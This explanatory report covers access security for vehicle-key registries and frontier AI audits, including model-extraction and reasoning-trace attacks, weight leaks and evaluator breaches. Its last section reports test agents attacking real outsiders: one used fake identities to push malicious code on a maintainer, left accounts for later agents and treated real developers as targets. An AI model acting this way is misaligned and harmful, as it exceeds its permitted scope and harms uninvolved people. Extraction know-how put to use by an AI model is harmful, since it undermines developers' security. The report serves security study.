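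Some members had given their passwords to brokers who offered to fetch codes for them. Others shared one login among several colleagues, so most of the people using it had never had a background check. Donny Seyfer, who ran NASTF, said, "We had vehicles stolen that way," but did not say how many. Missing paperwork doesn't prove theft, so the audit doesn't mean that a fifth of the registry's members were helping criminals.

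The audit shows that a background check is not enough if people can pass their credentials to someone else. NASTF had run the registry for 11 years before it acted on this scale. It then introduced software that made members complete an ownership form before they could proceed. More recently it has added a passcode from an app on the member's phone, which makes casual sharing harder.

Criminals have also tried to join the registry under other people's names. NOLN's *NASTF Cautions Businesses on Avoiding Identity Theft* describes a case in which someone copied a locksmith company's licences and insurance certificate from its website, altered them and used them to open an account. Two layers of the background check could not verify the applicant, and NASTF closed the account and referred the case to the police. NASTF had found at least one such account before.

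Members carried out more than 471,000 secure transactions in a year, or about 44 each, according to CollisionWeek's *NASTF Highlights SDRM Vetting as Programming-Tool Vehicle Theft Threats Evolve* (2026). Vetting can therefore operate on a large scale, but the figure does not measure how many transactions led to a theft. If one in 1,000 were dishonest, the registry would still be helping thieves more than once a day. SERMI, which is new in most countries, also lacks reliable figures on misuse.

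National theft figures don't show how the registry affected theft. Americans reported more than a million vehicle thefts in both 2022 and 2023, when the registry had existed for 15 years. But some of the increase in thefts involved Kia and Hyundai models without an immobiliser, the device that stops an engine from starting without the right key, and thieves could steal those without using the registry. Thefts then fell by 23% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to an insurers' analysis reported in CollisionWeek's *Vehicle Theft*. Better security in cars, police work and other changes could explain that fall as easily as vetting.

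Authorised dealers can leak codes too. A motorcycle gang stole more than 150 Jeep Wranglers, worth about $4.5 million, in San Diego County from 2014 onwards (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *Leader of Hooligans Motorcycle Gang Admits Stealing Jeeps throughout San Diego County*, 2019). According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators sent Chrysler a list of about 20 stolen Jeeps, and the company found that someone had requested a duplicate key for nearly every one. Almost all the requests had apparently come through one dealership in Mexico.

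Keeping independent repairers out would not have stopped those thefts, because the requests came through a dealer. Chrysler's records helped investigators find the source, but apparently nobody had noticed one dealership requesting keys for so many cars located in another country. The company would have prevented more thefts if it had monitored the records for unusual requests as they arrived.

Thieves can avoid the registry by using a tool that does not check for credentials. Some steal these tools from repair shops and locksmiths' vans, and have ambushed locksmiths to get them, as Seyfer describes in Autobody News' *Bridge OEM Collision Repair Info Gap, Prevent High-Tech Car Theft with NASTF*. Independent toolmakers therefore began adding the registry's checks to their products in 2024, according to NASTF's *Scan Tool Security Validation Program*. The checks make a stolen tool much less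 useful to a thief because a user must enter a registry ID and a passcode before adding a key, though not before running ordinary diagnostics.

The programme is voluntary, so a criminal can buy from a company that has not joined. WTOP reported that thieves in the Washington area had used Autel's devices. In July 2026 Autel (2026) announced that it would phase in the checks from the third quarter of the year. It said it sold through vetted dealers in the United States, but WTOP found the devices on open sale. Tools that people already own may keep working without the checks unless the manufacturer can force an update.

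Vetting also burdens honest repairers. Registration in the United States cost $425 every two years when Seyfer described the scheme, apart from any fees carmakers charged for information. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026), a report by repair advocates on manufacturers' software, describes much larger burdens. Mechanics surveyed for the report estimated that buying software, downloading it, logging in and waiting took 1.25 hours for each repair that needed it, and 88% had turned work away in the past year because they lacked the right software. These figures reflect subscriptions and technical delays as well as security checks, so they do not measure the effect of vetting alone.

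Wiens and colleagues want legislators to stop carmakers from requiring repairers to use secure gateways, which block unapproved diagnostic tools, for routine repairs. This demand is compatible with vetting people who make keys, since SERMI already exempts routine work from vetting. Carmakers would find it harder to use the risk of theft to justify locking garages out of brake repairs.

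## What can leak through an audit interface

An audit interface lets an evaluator test a frontier model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy, but the model's replies can still leak information. The text alone is enough to train another model to imitate some of the original's skills. The scores the model gives to possible next tokens can also reveal parts of its weights. In the best-known attack on commercial models, researchers recovered one layer, a tiny share of the weights.

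### One request

The simplest audit interface returns only text, but that text can be sensitive. For example, an evaluator might ask an unreleased model to find a security flaw in a piece of software. If the model finds one, its reply describes a way to attack that software. The reply contains no weights, though a large collection of such replies could be used to train an imitator.

Visible reasoning shows which parts of the program the model examined and which ideas it dropped. This helps the evaluator tell whether the model can't find the flaw or is refusing to. It also gives an imitator more to learn from, and it may contain hazardous details that the final answer omits. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered the normally hidden reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The model's reply to a question about easily stolen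 cars only advised carmakers, but its reasoning listed the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

Token probabilities, which show how close the model came to choosing other words, can reveal details of the model's design and sometimes of what it has read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest token scores were enough to recover attributes of an input that a user might expect to stay hidden. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes using such scores to reconstruct a hidden prompt. If an evaluator tests a model on real customers' data or with a confidential system prompt, the scores might therefore expose information that isn't apparent in the replies.

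Activations could show whether the model had recognised the flaw without mentioning it. Each layer produces thousands of values for every token, and counting them reveals the model's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The evaluator may not need every layer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several ways to inspect a model one layer at a time.

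Gradients can help an evaluator find a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model ignore flaws. They are risky to release because they depend directly on the weights, and a full set has one number for every weight. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover a model's parameters. But the studies they cite fall well short of copying a frontier model. One recovered a network with only two layers, and another recovered the private last layer of a model whose other layers were public. Ordinary customers don't receive gradients, so researchers have had little chance to try such attacks on commercial language models.

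An evaluator with fine-tuning access can train the model on solved security exercises and test it again. The result shows how much ability was missing or suppressed before. The exercises may be more dangerous than the result if leaked, because anyone else who could fine-tune the model might reuse them to undo its safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for queries and high for reading a model's internals. The high rating covers access to weights as well as activations, so it probably overstates the risk of an interface that returns only activations. They consider permission to change a model the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor. Their ratings are indicative and rest partly on expert judgement.

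### How researchers recovered a model's last layer

In 2023 OpenAI declined to publish the size of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Its API still returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and a setting called logit bias let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that these two functions together revealed a model's last layer.

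The last layer multiplies the model's internal representation of a text, a list **x** of *h* numbers, by a table of weights **W**. The result, **z** = **Wx**, is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The width *h* is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have more than 100,000 tokens. However many lists of scores someone collects, at most *h* of them can be independent, and the rest are combinations of those, so counting the independent lists gives the width.

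A thief can also recover **W** from the same lists, except for an unknown change of coordinates. The recovered layer contains information about the model, but the thief could not use it to generate text without the earlier layers.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, which were 1,024 and 2,048 wide. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the gpt-3.5-turbo widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the full last layers of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not attempt it.

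OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several defences, including removing logit bias or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. A provider could also refuse requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Each defence would restrict honest customers, some of whom use logit bias to control the form of a model's output.

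The attack recovered only a small part of each model. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 131,072, the last layer would contain about 1.1 billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning the last one. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which reported the same weakness at about the same time, argues that providers did not need to change their APIs. Customers could use the leak to detect when a provider had altered a model, which made it a modest auditing tool.

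### What later work found

Providers did not all restrict the same functions. *What do your logits know?* reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still returned the top 20 scores in 2026. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial APIs now return a score only for the token the model chose and do not offer logit bias.

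Ellis and colleagues used 32 openly available models to test what even this limited interface reveals. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion weights, they also used response times to estimate the number of layers and the total size, with an average error of about 53%. These estimates are precise enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but not to rebuild either. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, which would take about 55 years to collect at 10 million tokens a day. A rival could more easily estimate a model's size from text alone, as other researchers have done by testing how many obscure facts models can reproduce.

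Logit bias can leak information even when the interface returns no scores. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic let a customer work out a model's original scores from the tokens it chooses. They used this to recover the last layer, about 33,000 weights, of one very small model. In their tests, subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the customer's bias closed the leak without changing which tokens the model chose.

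Hiding scores does much less to stop imitation. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a small model on maths problems, which raised its score on a test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this improvement to a copy of the original model. The copy recovered 12% of the gain when trained on the highest token scores, 56% when trained on all the scores, and 96% when trained on the first model's written solutions. The copy started out identical to the model it was imitating, an advantage that a rival imitating a closed model would not have. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer who removes log-probabilities but returns full worked answers is protecting the material that is less useful for imitation.

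A model's answers are more useful to an imitator when they come with its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and trained a small model on the replies. The small model scored 68.4% on a maths test when trained on the answers alone, and 76.0% when the researchers added their own reconstructions of the hidden reasoning.

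Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The companies sent this reasoning to customers as encrypted text, which the customer's software returned with the next request. Because the encryption did not bind the text to one customer or conversation, the researchers could recover a readable version. The recovered text closely matched the length the companies reported, which suggests that most of it was accurate. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the companies.

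For a lasting fix, they propose storing the reasoning on the provider's servers or making each encrypted block work only for the customer and conversation it came from. Evaluators could also leak secrets they can't read by publishing transcripts that contain these blocks. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks that people had posted online and found 182 passwords, keys and other credentials.

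### How much data an interface can carry

A model with one trillion one-byte weights takes up about 1 TB. Suppose an audit interface returns 10 million tokens a day from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2^17), so each token can carry at most 17 bits. The interface could then carry about 21 MB a day, and copying all the weights at that rate would take about 129 years.

Richer answers raise the ceiling quickly. The table assumes two bytes for each score or activation and a width of 8,192.

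| Returned for each token | Most it could carry per day | Shortest time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21 MB | 129 years |
| The 20 likeliest tokens and their scores | 0.8 GB | 3 years |
| One layer's activations | 164 GB | 6 days |
| A score for every token in the vocabulary | 2.6 TB | 9 hours |

These are upper limits on what the channel can carry. A model answering ordinary questions leaks far less, because its answers do not list its weights. The scores are also partly redundant, because the last layer calculates all 131,072 of them from 8,192 numbers. Someone who already knew that layer would learn no more from the scores than from those numbers.

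An imitator, however, needs far less than 1 TB. If each of the 10,000 replies in the GPT-5.4 mini experiment had been 12,000 tokens long, they would have totaled 120 million tokens, which the evaluator in this example would receive in 12 days. The 129-year figure is therefore good evidence that copying a model through its text is impractical, but not that imitating it is.

The upper limits on leakage become realistic if someone can choose what the server sends. An attacker who had broken into the server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) estimates that a 1 TB model could be stolen this way in about a day if the server sent roughly 1 TB of traffic daily. The developer could extend the time needed to more than 200 days by comparing replies with those of a trusted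 copy of the model.

Such checks work less well for small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested an alarm that adds up evidence over many replies. It quickly caught cruder attacks but missed one that leaked about 0.03 bits per token over 250 replies. At that rate and 10 million tokens a day, copying a 1 TB model would take about 72,000 years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens.

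An evaluator may be able to control what the developer's server sends out without breaking into it. Under the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues favour, the evaluator's code runs on the developer's machines. Code that can read the weights can also copy them into its results unless the developer limits its output. Many tests need very little output. For instance, an evaluator who trains a classifier on the model's activations to check for sycophancy may need only the classifier's accuracy, not the activations.

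### Auditors and paying customers

Millions of paying customers already receive far more text than a few auditors would. Ten million tokens are about 40 MB of plain text, well under 0.1% of the daily traffic in Rinberg and colleagues' example. A provider also knows less about most customers than it would about a vetted auditor, and one attacker can open many customer accounts. An auditor has a named login and an agreed test plan, so the provider should notice unusual requests more easily.

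The attacks on commercial APIs described above needed only ordinary customer access. A rival who wants a model's answers for distillation can buy them, often through accounts that hide who is paying. Giving a few vetted auditors text outputs from a model already on sale therefore adds very little exposure.

The comparison between auditors and customers fails when auditors get richer answers. Charnock and colleagues' middle access level includes log-probabilities and control over sampling, so a law requiring that level could force developers to restore functions they had restricted for security. Providing a score for every vocabulary entry would make a much larger difference. The most data one evaluator could extract would then equal the most that about 123,000 customers could extract together if each received the same number of tokens as text.

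The amount of data that leaks matters much less for reduced-safeguard models, because a single reply could contain a usable method of attack. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use the model until the developer noticed, without needing to extract it. Heavy public use of the ordinary version is weak evidence about this risk, since customers never receive the reduced-safeguard version.

Auditors may also have access before release, when a rival would learn something just from the model's size or abilities. A private interface also gets less scrutiny than a public one. Outside researchers found the weaknesses in the commercial APIs and reported them, which gave providers a chance to respond. A similar flaw in an audit interface with a handful of users could remain for years unless the developer invited outsiders to test the interface, perhaps with an openly available model behind it.

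## Sharing model weights with outsiders

When a developer shares weights instead of opening an audit interface, the recipient runs its own copy of the model on machines other than the developer's. Two models shared this way have leaked, one from Meta and one from Mistral, a French AI company. Developers have since tried more secure arrangements, such as an isolated government network and protected hardware in customers' data centres.

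### What the developer gives up

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) points out that nobody can retract a downloadable model once it has spread worldwide, so a bad decision in one country creates lasting risks in all the others.

The recipient can also remove the safeguards. Filters are separate programs that check requests and replies on the developer's servers, so someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Refusals are harder to remove because training builds them into the weights, but more training can undo them. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and others removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200.

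Once a developer shares a model's weights, it cannot fix flaws in copies it does not control. It also cannot see what people ask those copies, so it cannot notice or ban someone preparing an attack. The same privacy attracts legitimate users. NTIA notes that hospitals and financial firms can run a local copy without sharing their data with the developer.

Stealing a frontier model's weights saves a thief most of the model's cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running it cost perhaps half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

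Developers share weights in five main ways:

| Recipient | What the recipient gets | What limits further copying |
|---|---|---|
| Approved researchers | A download under licence | Licence terms and traceable links |
| Business partner | A copy on the partner's servers | A contract and the partner's security |
| Government laboratory | A copy on an isolated network | Isolation, security clearances and secrecy laws |
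| Customer with protected hardware | An encrypted copy that only approved machines can run | The hardware and a contract |
| The public | An open download | Almost nothing |

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study large models. ThePrint reported that Meta offered the models under a non-commercial licence to people affiliated with government, civil society and academia. Meta approved applications case by case and sent successful applicants a link to download the weights.

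On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for LLaMA, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. They shared it as a torrent, meaning that people who downloaded the file also passed pieces of it to others, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who writes as shawwn, found a working Meta download link among the torrent's files. He thought it was the leaker's personal link from Meta, included by mistake. He expected Meta could trace the leaker by checking the link against its records, though this would not have recovered the model. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes uploading a complete copy of the model to a commercial storage service.

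Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure. "Accidental" describes Meta's part better than the leaker's, since the leaker deliberately uploaded the files in breach of the licence.

In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They called the leak predictable and said Meta seemed to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what technical safeguards it had used. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API or letting them run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's systems. Either would have allowed much of the research on bias and false statements that Meta said it wanted to support.

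The senators had less evidence of harm. They noted that LLaMA would write a message asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, which ChatGPT refused to do. The actual uses they listed were milder, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. More serious misuse could have gone unnoticed because Meta could not log what people did with their copies.

A Meta spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the result was worse than either full openness or full secrecy. The model was still fairly closed to the general public, he said, but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

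By July 2023 Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA. Checking that many people carefully would have taken a large staff. Meta then released the next version, Llama 2, to the public for free, which suggests that it did not consider the leak a disaster.

### Mistral and other business partners

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the old model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy was compressed, which made it easier to run on ordinary computers.

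It also contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company recognise its own model. The watermark did not prevent the leak. Mensch responded lightly, suggesting that the user who posted the model might consider crediting Mistral. RAND cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as evidence that at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked beyond recovery by 2024.

Larger developers also place their models with business partners. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, and Amazon runs Anthropic's Claude on AWS. These partners have much larger security teams than a typical evaluator, so their record is weak evidence of whether a small firm or a university could protect weights. But the arrangements show that developers will accept some risk from keeping weights on another company's machines when this helps them sell their models.

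### How secure a recipient would need to be

RAND's report defines five security levels that can be used to compare recipients. Each level should stop one of five classes of attacker, grouped by "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5, and includes the protections of the levels below it. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials.

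| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
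| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and secure enclaves |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security |

The levels are rough benchmarks, and RAND did not intend them as a complete standard. The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about what it would take to stop states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

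A second copy of the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, however well the developer guards the first. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among its 38 routes to theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary published in 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If such a company sent its weights to an evaluator at SL2, a criminal group might be able to steal them from the evaluator even if it could not steal them from the company. An evaluator at SL3 would not expose the weights to a new class of attacker, but it would give state hackers a second target, and neither organisation could reliably keep them out.

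The experts also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or impractical. Sharing the weights with an outside organization would add its engineers and system administrators to the developer's total. RAND suggests that tightly restricted interfaces could let more people work with a model without being able to copy it, but someone who receives an ordinary file of weights doesn't have to use such an interface.

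In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for AI data centres. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND also applied its method to the ideas behind a model and identified 44 ways to steal them. It noted that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these ideas. A recipient who protected the weights perfectly could therefore still leak valuable knowledge about how a developer built its model.

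### Isolated networks and protected hardware

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories responsible for America's nuclear weapons, would use the model. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network so that scientists could use the model with classified information that they could not send to OpenAI's servers.

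An isolated network also prevents the developer from monitoring the model as it usually would. OpenAI said it would review the laboratories' planned uses of the model, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. This restores some oversight, but it relies on the laboratories to tell OpenAI what they are doing.

A nuclear weapons laboratory already has some of the protections that RAND requires for SL5, including isolated networks and rules for handling top-secret material. But RAND counts break-ins to isolated networks among its 38 routes, and its examples of serious breaches include those at American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. No theft from Venado seems to have become public, though a laboratory might keep one secret. The case offers little evidence about sharing weights with auditors, because few evaluators could match a weapons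 laboratory's security and the laboratories wanted the model for scientific work.

In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models to customers who cannot send data off their premises, on machines in their own data centres, including ones with no internet connection. The machines can use secure enclaves, which protect data while a chip is processing it. The weights stay encrypted until a check confirms that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The customer can send questions and read answers but should not be able to read the weights.

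RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. The remaining weakness is that the customer has the machine. Someone with unlimited time alone with it could try to open the hardware or infer its secrets from signals such as power use. RAND lists both kinds of attack.

With a sealed copy, unlike an API, a government agency could test the model with classified questions about nuclear weapons without showing them to the developer. But an auditor could examine activations or fine-tune the model only if the developer had built those functions into the sealed software. The developer could offer the same functions through white-box tools on its own servers, without sending out the weights.

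### Why shared copies leak

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has probability *p* of leaking a model, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.1% per recipient, the total risk is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with 1,000. Meta sent LLaMA to many people it hardly knew, so a leak was likely even if nearly all of them were honest.

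Mistral, however, had shared its model with only a few customers. If five recipients each had a 0.1% risk of leaking, the chance of any leak would be about 0.5%. Mistral may have been very unlucky, but more likely the risk for each customer was much higher. Mensch said the company had distributed the model "quite openly". Sharing a model with only a few customers offers little protection if many employees at each one can copy the file.

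Contracts did not prevent the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. LLaMA's licence restricted what researchers could do with the model, but someone shared it anyway. Meta's personal links and Mistral's watermark could help the companies find the source of a leak, which might deter a careful person. They would be less likely to deter someone who expected to stay anonymous or an employee who did not think about the consequences. A stronger contract with large penalties might lead a recipient to supervise its staff more closely, but the penalties would apply only after the model had leaked.

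In both leaks, the recipient could copy a usable file. This looks like the main weakness, because it let one person defeat every other safeguard. The arrangements at Los Alamos and in Google's protected hardware make copying harder, but they also have better-vetted recipients and stronger contracts or laws. If no weights leaked from them, it would still be unclear which of these protections was responsible. Two leaks are too few to separate the causes statistically, but they show that approving recipients and making them accept a licence is not enough to keep weights secret.

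### Where similar models are already public

A leak of model weights does less harm if attackers can already download an equally capable model. RAND excludes public models from its advice because protecting one copy is pointless when anyone can get another. Criminals have used public models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for phishing and writing malware that its creator built from an openly available model in 2023. A criminal who can build such a tool has little reason to steal a closed model of similar ability.

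"Similar" has to mean similar in the dangerous ability in question. A public model may match a closed one at writing essays and still be much worse at finding security flaws. The comparison also changes over time. If public models reach the same level a year after a leak, the thief has a year's head start. With a model that can help design a pathogen, that could be enough time to do enormous damage.

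A leaked copy can also endanger a service that is still running. Attackers could privately test as many prompts as they like on the copy to find ones that defeat its safeguards, then try those prompts on the developer's version. A public model from another company would be a less accurate guide to which prompts work. Kembery and colleagues raise the possibility that attackers could use older, unprotected models to break the safeguards of newer ones.

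Public models also reduce the benefits of sharing closed weights. A researcher developing a new way to read activations can usually start with a public model, and other researchers can check the results on the same weights. LLaMA served this purpose in 2023, when academics had few strong models to study. Kembery and colleagues warn that too much restriction can delay safety research, and that limits on fine-tuning may hurt people who use languages that models handle poorly. Public models can meet many of these needs without giving anyone a copy of a frontier developer's best system.

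An auditor cannot learn from even good public models whether a particular closed model has a hidden backdoor or is concealing an ability during tests. The auditor has to examine the closed model itself, so the case for deep access to it remains strong. The case for sending out its weights is much weaker, because the auditor needs to test the model but rarely needs to keep a copy.

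## Security failures at evaluators and contractors

An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers holds logins, confidential results and, often, access to a model with reduced safeguards, even though it doesn't hold the weights. Several evaluators and contractors had security failures in 2026. In some cases, people used models or accounts without permission. In others, nobody broke in, but the models under test attacked real people and organisations. Models did the same in developers' own tests, and the most damaging case happened inside OpenAI.

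### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. A handful of people in a private Discord group that looks for unreleased models began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. That job gave the group part of the access it needed. The members then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. If each person had needed separate permission for this model, guessing its location would probably not have been enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that,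 before the release, a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database.

Anthropic may have learned of the problem from the press. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and still had access to the model when Bloomberg published. Anthropic then said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. Jungco (2026) reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks. In late April Anthropic was still investigating and had not described any remedy.

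The vendor's identity and job were unclear, so the case is better evidence about contractors in general than about evaluators. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak "bound to happen". But the group did not obtain the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which Meta and Mistral could not do when their models leaked.

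### Attacks on METR

The evaluator METR had two security incidents in the spring. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) on a personal cloud server. The web app that controlled them, which AI had largely written, had a flaw that turned off the login check without warning. An attacker found the server, took a key to a developer's API and used it for three weeks.

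The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR the credits for free. METR (2026) explains that its staff missed the theft partly because their own evaluations use huge amounts of text and cause many odd errors. The key also had no spending limit, but it worked only for models already sold to the public. METR keeps keys for unreleased models and reduced-safeguard models behind separate barriers, and this researcher had none of those keys.

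In May hackers made a longer attempt to break into METR. They scanned its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off and thinks the hackers wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results through its public website. The database should have contained only results from public models, but someone had added outputs from more sensitive ones by mistake.

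An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same page in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw or seen any private data. It called both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys.

These incidents support developers' fear that hackers will target evaluators. They also show that an evaluator can limit the damage by denying most of its staff sensitive access. This barrier depends on the evaluator sorting its own data correctly, and it partly failed in May because the evaluator made a sorting mistake.

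### The UK institute's July test

The failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came from models it had permission to test, not from stolen access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in July that compared two simulated computer networks. Seven models made 122 attempts to break into the networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which it could do as a trusted tester.

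In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that were not part of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no lasting harm but acknowledged that some attempts had failed only narrowly, stopped by a person's care rather than by a technical barrier.

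On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, they stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been active since 25 July, so outsiders had been exposed for up to three days. General security monitoring caught the activity because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert (OpenAI, 2026).

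AISI accepts that the design of its test contributed. Some agents received the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible without going beyond the rules. The instructions listed which systems agents could and could not attack, but set no limits on internet use. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the published instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes without breaking any rules.

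*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that other critics thought it obvious that the agents should not have had open internet access. This criticism is hard to answer because AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity four days after OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into another company. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough.

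Some agents behaved the same way even with correct instructions, so bad instructions don't fully explain the behavior. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote in its reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was "genuinely real". It still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

AISI researchers later repeated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in other developers' models, so an evaluator could not avoid the problem just by declining to test one company's model.

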